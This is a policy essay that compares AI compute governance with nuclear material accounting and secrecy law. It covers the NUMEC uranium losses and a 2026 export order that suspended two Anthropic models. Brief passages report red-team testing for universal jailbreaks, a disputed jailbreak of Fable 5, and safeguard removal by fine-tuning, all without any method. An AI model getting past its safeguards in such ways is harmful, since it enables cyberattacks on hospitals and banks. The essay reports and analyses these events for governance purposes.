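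Formulas for computers have gone out of date before. Until 2006 the government rated exported computers in millions of theoretical operations per second. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that this measure could no longer distinguish specialised supercomputers, which mattered more for security, from machines built with cheap, widely available processors. The nuclear formula doesn't have this problem because the physical properties of uranium-235 don't change.

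An exporter must also add up the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips in an application and state the sum, according to the regulations on CustomsMobile. A shipment of 1,000 H100s has a combined TPP of about 15.8 million. This is similar to the nuclear practice of adding up grams, and it lets officials compare shipments of different chips.

### The formula for a training run

A legal training threshold is based on the number of operations used to train a model, whichever chips perform them. The number of H100s needed to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days depends on the chip's top speed and the share of that speed it reaches in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another, so 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption for that share.

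Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the calculation is:

10^26 ÷ (989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,500 chips

Ten thousand H100s could do the same work in about four months at full speed, or almost ten months at 40 per cent of full speed. A cluster of 32,500 H100s draws about 45 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. That is as much as a small city, so a developer could hardly hide the cluster in an ordinary office building.

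Unlike TPP, the threshold does not take into account the length of the numbers. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers can perform about twice as many operations on the same chips, and would reach 10^26 with about 16,000 H100s. Some developers already train partly with 8-bit numbers. One company could therefore exceed the threshold while another, using the same hardware for the same time, stayed below it.

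The 5,000-gram limit has a rough basis in physics, because too small a mass cannot sustain a chain reaction. A model does not change in any comparable way when its training reaches 10^26 operations. Lawmakers chose that number to cover a few of the largest developers, and the European Union chose 10^25, a tenth as much, for its AI Act. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold soon covers many more models than lawmakers intended.

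Ansari's more serious objection is that all these laws depend on figures developers report themselves. No government has an independent technical way to confirm how many operations a run took or whether a company has disclosed all its runs. Unlike a container of uranium, which an inspector can weigh years after it arrived, a finished calculation leaves no material to weigh.

### Accounting for nuclear material

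A plant that handles fissile material has to compare its records with the material physically present. It takes the stock at the start of the period, adds what came in, and subtracts what went out and the amount it counts at the end. The result is the "inventory difference", which the industry used to call "material unaccounted for".

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 400 kilograms of uranium-235, receives 900 and ships 850. Its records should show 450 kilograms remaining. If the staff find only 447, the 3-kilogram difference is not proof of theft, because uranium sticks to the insides of pipes, collects in filters and leaves with the waste, and every scale and chemical test has some error. A plant can even find more uranium than its records show.

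The NRC therefore limits the error as well as the difference. At a factory that uses low-enriched uranium, twice the standard error of the difference must stay below 9 kilograms of uranium-235 or 0.25 per cent of the material that passed through the accounts, whichever is greater. The 9-kilogram limit would apply to the factory in the example, so its missing 3 kilograms might be only measurement error. The factory must also use a statistical test that has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a loss of a size the NRC sets for the site. The rules for bomb-grade material are stricter.

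Other rules make it harder to hide a loss between counts. According to the eCFR, a company that ships a gram or more must report the transfer by the end of the next working day, and the receiver must report it within ten days. A licensee that discovers a theft must tell the NRC within an hour. The people who keep the accounts must be independent of those who run production. Enrichment plants must estimate the uranium inside their running equipment at least every 65 days and watch for signs of enrichment beyond the licensed level.

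The NRC also relaxes its rules for bomb-usable material that is too big or heavy for one person to carry off unnoticed. It does the same for containers with less than 50 grams on the formula's scale, because a thief would have to take more than a hundred of them to collect a formula quantity.

### The missing uranium at Apollo

The AEC asked much less of private companies at first. In 1955 it decided that it did not need special rules to stop licensees from losing or diverting fissile material. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in its *Review of Accountability Controls* (1967) that the AEC expected licensees to look after the material as "prudent businessmen" because uranium was expensive, they had to pay for what they lost, and the criminal penalties were severe.

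The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation, or NUMEC, tested this policy. Its factory in Apollo, Pennsylvania, turned government uranium into reactor fuel and recovered uranium from scrap. In 1961 the AEC's New York office told the company that its accounts met the agency's requirements. The next year, a team from AEC headquarters visited and found that NUMEC could not tell where in the plant its losses occurred and had gone more than a year without a physical inventory.

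The New York office protested that headquarters was judging NUMEC by the standards for government-owned plants, and proposed "generally accepted business standards" instead. The auditors said they knew of no such standards for fissile material. In 1964 another inspection found mislabelled containers and, on some contracts, more uranium than the company was supposed to have. The AEC threatened to cut off supplies but mostly relied on suggestions, and NUMEC kept promising to improve.

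In the spring of 1965, as NUMEC prepared to close a large contract with Westinghouse, it could not account for 61 kilograms of the highly enriched uranium, about 6 per cent of the total, according to Mattson in *The NUMEC Affair*. A wider investigation that November put the losses since the plant opened at 178 kilograms of uranium-235. The AEC could explain some of this as ordinary waste, but not 93.8 kilograms, almost 19 formula quantities. The IAEA assumes that a country might make a bomb from about 25 kilograms.

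NUMEC paid $929,000 for its losses and maintained that the unexplained part had also disappeared in processing. Many investigators suspected that the missing uranium had gone to Israel's weapons programme. In 1968 the CIA asked for a new investigation, apparently after finding traces of highly enriched uranium near the Israeli reactor at Dimona that matched the product of an American plant. In *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?*, Gilinsky and Mattson (2014) are persuaded that Israel took the missing uranium. Mattson elsewhere calls the evidence "strong but not incontrovertible", and much of it remains classified. The Justice Department never prosecuted NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro.

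The records were too poor to settle the question. In February 1966, AEC staff told the commissioners that the agency's system assumed honesty and financial responsibility, and might not reveal a deliberate and systematic diversion. A company could meet its financial responsibility by paying for missing uranium, even if the uranium was never found.

The AEC reviewed its 1955 policy and in May 1966 decided to rely more on firm requirements. In January 1967 it approved rules requiring certain licensees to submit written accounting procedures and take a physical inventory at least once a year. General Accounting Office auditors traced the problems at NUMEC's Apollo plant directly to the old policy and thought the AEC should have considered keeping an inspector there. The office does not say outright that NUMEC caused the change, but the auditors' finding and the timing make a connection very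 likely. When NUMEC counted its stock in April 1967, the AEC had to postpone its own check because about half the uranium was in scrap.

NUMEC bears on AI in two ways. The missing uranium belonged to the government, so federal ownership did not guarantee federal control. The policy that failed at Apollo also closely resembles current US policy on domestic chips, which relies on owners to look after expensive equipment. A cloud company has a strong reason to notice if someone steals its chips but less reason to ask what paying customers do with them, and a dealer has a reason not to question a smuggler who wants to buy chips.

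### How far chips resemble enriched uranium

The best-known proposal to copy nuclear accounting comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and hostile small states. They argue that both products are difficult and costly to make, and that having more of either gives its owner more power. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train models and the models' scores on standard tests.

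One proposal would require sellers to get a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Trusted companies could skip the licence if they reported every resale and move. Inspectors would compare the chips on site with the declared stock, with help from cameras that show signs of tampering. They would also confirm that old chips had been destroyed, to prevent secret resale. New firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could estimate the chip's location from the time signals take to reach it from known points. The estimate is accurate only to tens or hundreds of kilometres, but that is usually enough to show which country the chip is in.

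Chips are in some ways easier to account for than uranium. They come in whole units with serial numbers, and none are lost to evaporation or left as residue in pipes. If a data centre should have 10,000 chips and an inspector counts 9,990, ten are missing, and the inspector needs no statistical test to tell whether the difference is real. But Hendrycks and colleagues present their register as an extension of export controls. A register that began at the border would have no opening inventory of the chips inside the United States, which are most of the world's supply, so officials could not tell whether a chip found in China had come from a warehouse in Texas.

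Strictly speaking, chips should be compared with the machines that enrich uranium, not with uranium itself. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares a chip to one of these machines, a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Nuclear inspectors track both the machines and the enriched uranium, whereas a register of chips would cover only the machines and not the models they produce.

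Inspectors at an enrichment plant worry about "breakout time", the shortest time in which a country could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A similar figure for AI is the time a cluster would take to reach a training threshold. Google's five million H100-equivalents could in theory perform 10^26 operations in about 14 hours. In practice Google could not connect them all for one run, but a tenth would take only six days. An annual inventory of the chips would give officials almost no evidence of whether a run of that size had taken place.

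Remote use widens the gap. A thief has to remove uranium from the building, but a customer in another country can rent a chip without moving it. Every chip in a data centre could be accounted for while a banned company was training a model there. BIS wrote its November 2026 remote-access rule for this reason. A government that wants to know who is using the chips needs records of customers and workloads as well as a count of hardware.

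Cloud companies already hold some of those records in their billing data, which show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling compute and finds that billing data are ready for use now. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in electricity use and network traffic. It was right 95 per cent of the time in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who is trying to disguise the work.

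An on-chip meter that counted operations would be more like a nuclear inspector's instruments. H100s contain counters of this kind, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. The paper recommends aiming for equipment that reveals tampering, which the IAEA accepts, since no one can build equipment that is impossible to tamper with. For the next few years, at least, a domestic system would have to depend mainly on records that cloud companies and developers keep themselves, as the AEC depended on NUMEC's records.

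### General use, ageing and copying

Critics say the comparison fails at a more basic level. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear technology has a few main uses and supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy. It adds that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think nuclear regulators had an easier task because a country can run power reactors without making bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium. No similar step separates a helpful AI model from a harmful one, since a model that helps design medicines may also help design poisons.

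Civilian and military nuclear technology overlap more than Klyman and Piliero suggest. France separates plutonium from used fuel on an industrial scale to make new reactor fuel, and the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But Klyman and Piliero are right that nuclear inspectors can learn a lot from the material itself. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent has few civilian uses, so finding it in an unexpected place is a warning. Inspectors would learn less from finding a cluster of 30,000 H100 chips, which could be used to choose advertisements, forecast the weather or train a dangerous model.

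A size limit deals with part of this objection. The NRC requires little more than paperwork from someone who holds a few grams of nuclear material, and a compute law could similarly ignore laptops, universities and most businesses. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small amounts of compute for this reason. Many large clusters that do ordinary work would still exceed the limit, and their owners would have to show that the work was ordinary.

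The two technologies also age differently. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years and uranium-235 about 700 million, so material from the 1940s is as dangerous as ever and must still be accounted for. AI chips lose most of their commercial value within several years, while better algorithms let developers do more with the same chip. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models falls by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a model that takes 32,500 H100s for 90 days now would take about 11,000 next year and 1,200 in three years.

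These trends give a regulator conflicting reasons for keeping or dropping old chips from a register. In a race between leading developers, the newest chips matter most, so the register could safely drop old ones. If the worry is a terrorist group with a model of fixed ability, old chips become more dangerous as algorithms improve. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute can often influence only when a capability spreads, and say that governments should use the delay to prepare defences. Nuclear controls have delayed the spread of weapons for much longer, and only nine countries have them eighty years after Hiroshima.

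The hardest difference to address is that AI models can be copied. Someone who downloads a model's weights has the finished product, while someone who obtains the design of a nuclear weapon still has to find the uranium or plutonium. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further, and that in 2024 many models just one generation behind the most advanced were free to download.

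Hendrycks and colleagues reply that governments should protect weights as well as chips, with much stronger security at AI companies. Stronger security helps prevent theft but doesn't stop a company from choosing to publish its weights. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that a country's power will depend on how many copies of a model it can run, as well as on how good the model is. A group with stolen weights and a few dozen chips could run a few copies, while a large AI company could run millions. Controlling chips therefore still limits large-scale use of a leaked model, though it offers little protection against a danger that needs only one copy.

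### Estimates of smuggling

AI Frontiers also cites large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China as proof that governments cannot restrict chips as they restrict plutonium. The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000.

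Other evidence suggests a similar scale. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in three months. At $40,000 each, that would be about 25,000 chips, or 100,000 a year at that rate. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

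The width of Grunewald and Fist's range matters as much as its middle. Even with NUMEC's very poor records, the AEC could say that 93.8 kilograms of uranium were unexplained, because it knew how much had entered and left the plant. Researchers who study chip smuggling have no such accounts and must rely on press reports, court cases and other indirect signs. Their highest figures are more than ten times their lowest. A register of sales and resales would narrow the range considerably, even if it didn't prevent any smuggling.

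Whether a leak of 140,000 chips means the controls have failed depends on their purpose. If all the chips were H100s, they could carry out four simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations in about 90 days, but would amount to only 8 per cent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A government that mainly wants to keep its own companies ahead of China's can tolerate that much leakage, but it is far too much for one that wants to prevent any unauthorised training above the threshold. Nuclear accountants have to meet that stricter standard. Congress was alarmed by losses at Apollo of 1.2 per cent of all the uranium-235 the plant had received.

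## Secrecy rules, and export law used on AI models inside the United States

Congress controlled nuclear knowledge as well as nuclear material. Under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, information about making atomic weapons or fissile material is secret from the moment anyone produces it, and a private citizen who reveals it can go to prison. No American law makes AI research secret in this way. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to take two of Anthropic's models away from Americans as well as foreigners. Congress had never explicitly granted such a power over AI inside the United States.

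### Restricted data

A document usually becomes an official secret when someone in the government judges that releasing it would harm the country and classifies it, under rules the President sets by executive order. Restricted data needs no such decision. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines it as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of fissile material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. This mattered to publishers because, as the lawyer James Goodale explained in *‘Born Classified’* (1979), the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it.

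Congress took this approach from the Manhattan Project, whose rigid controls it continued in 1946, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. The practical reason was that waiting for an official to classify information could leave it unprotected for too long. A university chemist, for example, might find a better way to extract plutonium before any official knew the method existed. Congress also tightened the bill after newspapers reported in February 1946 that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained atomic secrets.

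American physicists kept some of their nuclear research secret voluntarily before the 1946 Act made secrecy compulsory. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others began to withhold papers from publication, including one that showed graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and, without the withheld paper to correct them, turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*).

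The 1954 Act set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for anyone who passed on restricted data with reason to believe it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The government could also ask a court to block a planned disclosure. These rules apply to a conversation between two Americans inside the United States as much as to a letter sent abroad. To share restricted data with another country, the government needs an agreement for cooperation, as it does for exports of reactors and fuel. The same definition of restricted data therefore applies to both domestic secrecy and exports.

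Secrecy rules also apply to privately funded inventions. In 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of a laser enrichment process that an Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed commercially. The enrichment plant that the NRC licensed in Kentucky in 2026 will use that process.

Prosecutors have seldom used these provisions, partly because a public trial could reveal more secrets than the original leak. Mark and Scher note that a man arrested in 2008 had passed restricted data to an Israeli agent, but prosecutors charged him with espionage instead. The threat of prosecution may still have kept many people quiet, but there is no good way to measure that.

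### The Progressive case

A court has directly tested the born-secret rule only once. In early 1979 The Progressive, a monthly magazine, was preparing to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, a freelance writer who campaigned against nuclear weapons, had no security clearance and had stolen nothing. He had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews.

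In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily blocked publication of the article on 9 March. He then asked the two sides to agree on cuts. When they would not, he issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, barring publication while the case continued.

Warren had to deal with a 1971 precedent in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two of the justices would have allowed a ban only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. Warren found that the hydrogen bomb article met both this test and the terms of the Atomic Energy Act. In June, after a closed hearing, he denied the magazine's request to lift the injunction.

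The government gave up the case after a newspaper in Madison, the Press Connection, printed a letter in September that contained much the same information. An appeals court dismissed the case on 1 October, and The Progressive ran the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

Warren's ruling binds no other court, and the Supreme Court has never considered the born-secret rule. But the case shows that a judge may enforce the rule against a private citizen who obtained the information lawfully, at least when the subject is a hydrogen bomb. It gives much less support to secrecy about anything less destructive. It also showed that an injunction against one magazine could not stop other people from working out the same design.

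### Deemed exports

Export law can also apply to conversations inside the United States. Under the deemed-export rule in the Commerce Department's regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule does not cover releases to permanent residents. If a chip designer in California shows a controlled blueprint to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the designer needs the same permission as for sending the blueprint to China.

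This is much narrower than the rule on restricted data. Two American citizens can discuss a controlled chip design freely, and the regulations exempt technology that its owner has published. Restricted data stays classified until the government declassifies it, even if it has appeared in print.

The Commerce Department can also extend the rules without public notice or comment. BIS may send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often as a first step towards a public rule.

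### The order against Anthropic

By June 2026 Anthropic was offering two versions of its most powerful model. Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding software flaws, and only selected partners could use it. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company, the American and British governments and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous requests.

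Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then reportedly found a jailbreak of some kind. The two sides disagree about how serious it was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking Fable to read particular code and fix its faults. It said this turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

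At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Violations of export law can bring up to twenty years in prison, and Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones at short notice. Within hours, it had switched off both models for everyone.

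Officials may have expected this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration wanted Fable off the market altogether and knew that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it. The evidence is good, though it comes from an unnamed official, who told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. A ban that applied only to foreigners would have been poorly suited to that aim.

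The government backed down in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, and the permission covered foreign staff at those organisations and at Anthropic. He wrote in his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards for releasing these models. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if the company broke its commitments, according to *Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5*.

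Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request. The administration approved a general release on 8 July.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said the department had based it on an evaluation of the risks and had not simply reacted to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences, had not formally reviewed the letter, but Kessler said the law did not require them to. He added that developers who stayed outside the voluntary testing scheme in Executive Order 14409 now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal".

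### Whether the export regulations allowed it

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, asks whether an AI company exports anything when a foreigner types a question and receives an answer. Bloomberg had published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, so the essay could examine the legal grounds he gave.

One ground was a military-intelligence regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an export might serve the military-intelligence agencies of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the order also covered people with no apparent link to those agencies, such as a Canadian accountant, and Lutnick did not explain what military-intelligence use he had in mind. The other ground was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This fits an advanced AI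 model better, but it still applies only to exports, so the government has to show that giving someone access to a model counts as an export.

For users inside the United States, that means showing that Anthropic "releases" its technology whenever a foreign national uses Fable. BIS's own positions make this hard to argue. In a 2016 rule, it said that neither a brief look at an item nor potential access necessarily releases the technology in it. Fable's users see only its answers, not the weights, source code or design. BIS had also treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies had relied on for this position and that were still on the bureau's website.

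The government's best reply is that access to a model allows distillation, in which a rival asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models this way, so access could, over time, give away much of what the weights contain. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can slowly reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. If sharing object code is not a release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model a release. The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the regulations, though distilling a model may be much easier than reconstructing a large program.

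Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the order had at least a plausible basis and suggests another argument for it. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helped someone build a cyber weapon might therefore be controlled technology, and Anthropic plainly releases its models' answers to users. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention their answers or name any controlled item. Most of the dangerous answers also had not been generated yet.

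Rozenshtein points out that export law applies most easily to an AI model's weights. But Anthropic keeps its weights on servers that customers cannot access, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign staff, including researchers it might need to repair the safeguards. The Harvard essay also discusses the President's sanctions powers. The Treasury has already used these powers to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the sanctions statute protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

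The House passed its remote access bill in January 2026, which suggests it thought BIS did not already have that authority, though legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Lutnick lifted the order a week later, before a court could settle the question. Based on the published arguments, the government would probably have struggled to defend the ban on foreign users inside the United States.

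### Licensing without a licensing law

In October 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the government could use export controls in this way again. When an interviewer asked whether they were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said they were, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026). He said Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model. Michael is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, and is responsible for the government's relations with the companies.

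The old limits on exporting encryption, which Michael cited as a precedent, are an awkward one. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the rule that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. A district court and then a panel of appeals judges sided with him because source code could be protected speech. The appeals court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the case produced a binding precedent. The dispute was also about releasing software to the world, whereas the order against Anthropic led to Americans losing a service they already used.

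The order has critics on both the left and the right. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the testing scheme voluntary "in name only" and warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model and refuse it to the other. The libertarian Cato Institute objects that Anthropic could not have known the rule in advance and that officials did not treat similar models alike. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable skills. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework for voluntary testing was still unpublished in October, so developers could not look up the standard they had to meet.

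The lack of standards is a bigger problem because Anthropic had already quarreled with the administration. In February, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on the military use of its models. A federal judge found the designation unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order. This does not prove that officials acted out of spite, but without a published test, outsiders cannot tell whether the order was meant to protect security or to punish the company.

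A company that objects to such an order has few ways to appeal. The 2018 Act exempts export decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond the statute, as Legion LegalTech did, but it cannot ask a judge to decide whether the evidence was good enough to support the order.

The administration has a case. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks said, waiting for Congress could have left hospitals and banks exposed for months. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave officials some factual basis to worry about foreign military intelligence. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might legitimately have done the same, and Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models. So the dispute is mostly about who should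 create that power and what limits it should have.

In the nuclear case, Congress settled those matters in public. The 1954 Act set out the licensing power and its limits, and it let outsiders object, as the unions did over the Fermi 1 reactor. The AEC was often secretive, but when the Joint Committee learned what the AEC had concealed about Fermi 1, members could hold the agency to the Act, which they had the power to amend. By contrast, the members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June 2026 could only ask him what authority he was using.

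The June order was also a poor substitute for a domestic licence. It worked only because Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones. A developer that checked its users' nationality could have kept selling the model to every American, including any who meant to attack a hospital. The order would not have affected a dangerous model that a company trained and used only with American staff.

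### What a statute would need

Most of these analysts want Congress to act, and the law may require it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* predicts that courts would quickly block a formal licensing system that had no plausible basis in statute. The same essay warns that a mandatory system could entrench the largest AI companies, which would help design it.

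A licensing law would also have to survive the First Amendment. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat weights much like object code, as instructions to a machine that deserve little or no protection as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled and advises Congress to include protections for speech anyway. Court decisions on film censorship and other permits indicate that, to protect speech, the law must set clear standards, the agency must decide promptly, a judge must be able to review the decision, and the government must carry the burden of justifying a refusal. Lutnick's letter met only the requirement for a prompt decision.

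Speed is the hardest of them to write into law, because agencies usually take many months to make a rule. As a partial answer within existing export law, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish the technical features that make a model a concern, so that every developer would know whether its model qualified. The Center for American Progress would let the President restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The President could veto the override, as with nuclear exports since 1983, which would make it a weaker check.

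A secrecy law for AI research would face a much harder legal test than a licence to release a model. Courts would probably treat training methods as speech, because people write, publish and argue about them, so a ban on publishing them would have to meet the standard that Warren applied in 1979. Warren could point to a weapon that had already destroyed islands in the Pacific. In September 2025, Mark and Scher found no comparable demonstration of what AI could do. The break-ins by AI agents that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 have given the government more evidence, but nothing close to a hydrogen bomb. Congress would therefore find the secrecy rules the hardest part of the Atomic Energy Acts to copy, although they would be the most useful part for keeping AI methods from China.

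Secrets in AI may not last long either. Soon after Fable returned, an executive at the security company Cycode pointed to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights that reportedly matched Mythos at finding software flaws. The Atomic Energy Act, in the text published by GovInfo, requires continuous review of restricted data to identify what the government can safely release. An AI secrecy law would need much faster reviews, perhaps with an expiry date on each restriction. Otherwise, American researchers would soon be unable to discuss methods that their Chinese competitors had already published.

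## Which security hawks backed both nuclear controls, 1945 to 1981

In 1946 almost every security hawk in Washington wanted the government to monopolise atomic energy at home and withhold it from other countries, mainly to guard atomic secrets and supply the armed forces. By 1954 several of them favoured private reactors and nuclear exports. In the 1970s the hawks split over whether American companies should give up plutonium fuel to help persuade other countries to do the same.

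### Guarding the secret

The first proposal for federal control came from the War Department. In May 1945, two months before the first bomb test, Secretary of War Henry Stimson appointed a committee to recommend a law on atomic energy, and its draft became the May-Johnson bill. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, testified for the bill alongside Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the government's leading wartime science advisers. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that they told the House that only government control of atomic power could prevent its misuse.

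Groves opposed Senator McMahon's rival bill because, according to Atomic Archive, he thought its secrecy rules were weak and its role for the armed forces too small, and he did not want civilians to have custody of the bombs. He did not oppose it for giving the government too much power. He was just as strict about other countries. During the war he had helped set up an Anglo-American trust to buy as much of the world's uranium as it could, partly to keep it from anyone else.

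A Senate committee spent five months on the problem. Time's *The Congress* reported that its members all wanted to keep the secret of the bomb, though scientists insisted there was no secret to keep. The members argued about whether civilians or soldiers should guard the secret.

Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, did most to settle that argument. He had been an isolationist before the war and was now one of the Senate's sternest critics of the Soviet Union. In December 1945 he went to the White House to protest that American diplomats might offer Moscow atomic information before anyone had agreed on inspections. In March 1946, over McMahon's objection, the committee adopted Vandenberg's amendment giving a board of military officers a say in anything the board thought relevant to national defence. Scientists and their allies organised a large letter-writing campaign against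 it, and Vandenberg accepted a narrower version. The officers would advise only on military uses of atomic energy, but they could appeal to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, who could take a dispute to the President.

The Canadian spy case probably helped the first version pass. The committee voted between the Canadian inquiry's interim reports of 2 and 15 March (Government of Canada, 1946). There was still disagreement over whether the army or civilians should keep the secret. Representative Harold Knutson of Minnesota argued that every leak in Canada had come from a civilian, so the army would keep it more safely. Supporters of McMahon's bill accepted tighter secrecy rules but insisted on a civilian commission.

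### The House debate of July 1946

When the bill reached the House floor on 17 July, members who feared the Soviet Union spoke both for and against it. The Congressional Record (1946) shows they disagreed mainly about the army's role, patents and how long the law should last.

Clare Boothe Luce, a Connecticut Republican and a fierce anti-communist, supported the bill as a defence measure but disliked nearly everything else about it. She said parts of it could have come from "the most ardent Soviet Commissar". She thought its chief merit was that it let the government protect its monopoly of atomic weapons by taking over the materials, plants and knowledge needed to make them. She opposed seats for military officers on the commission because progress depended on two or three hundred scientists who, she feared, would not work for the army in peacetime.

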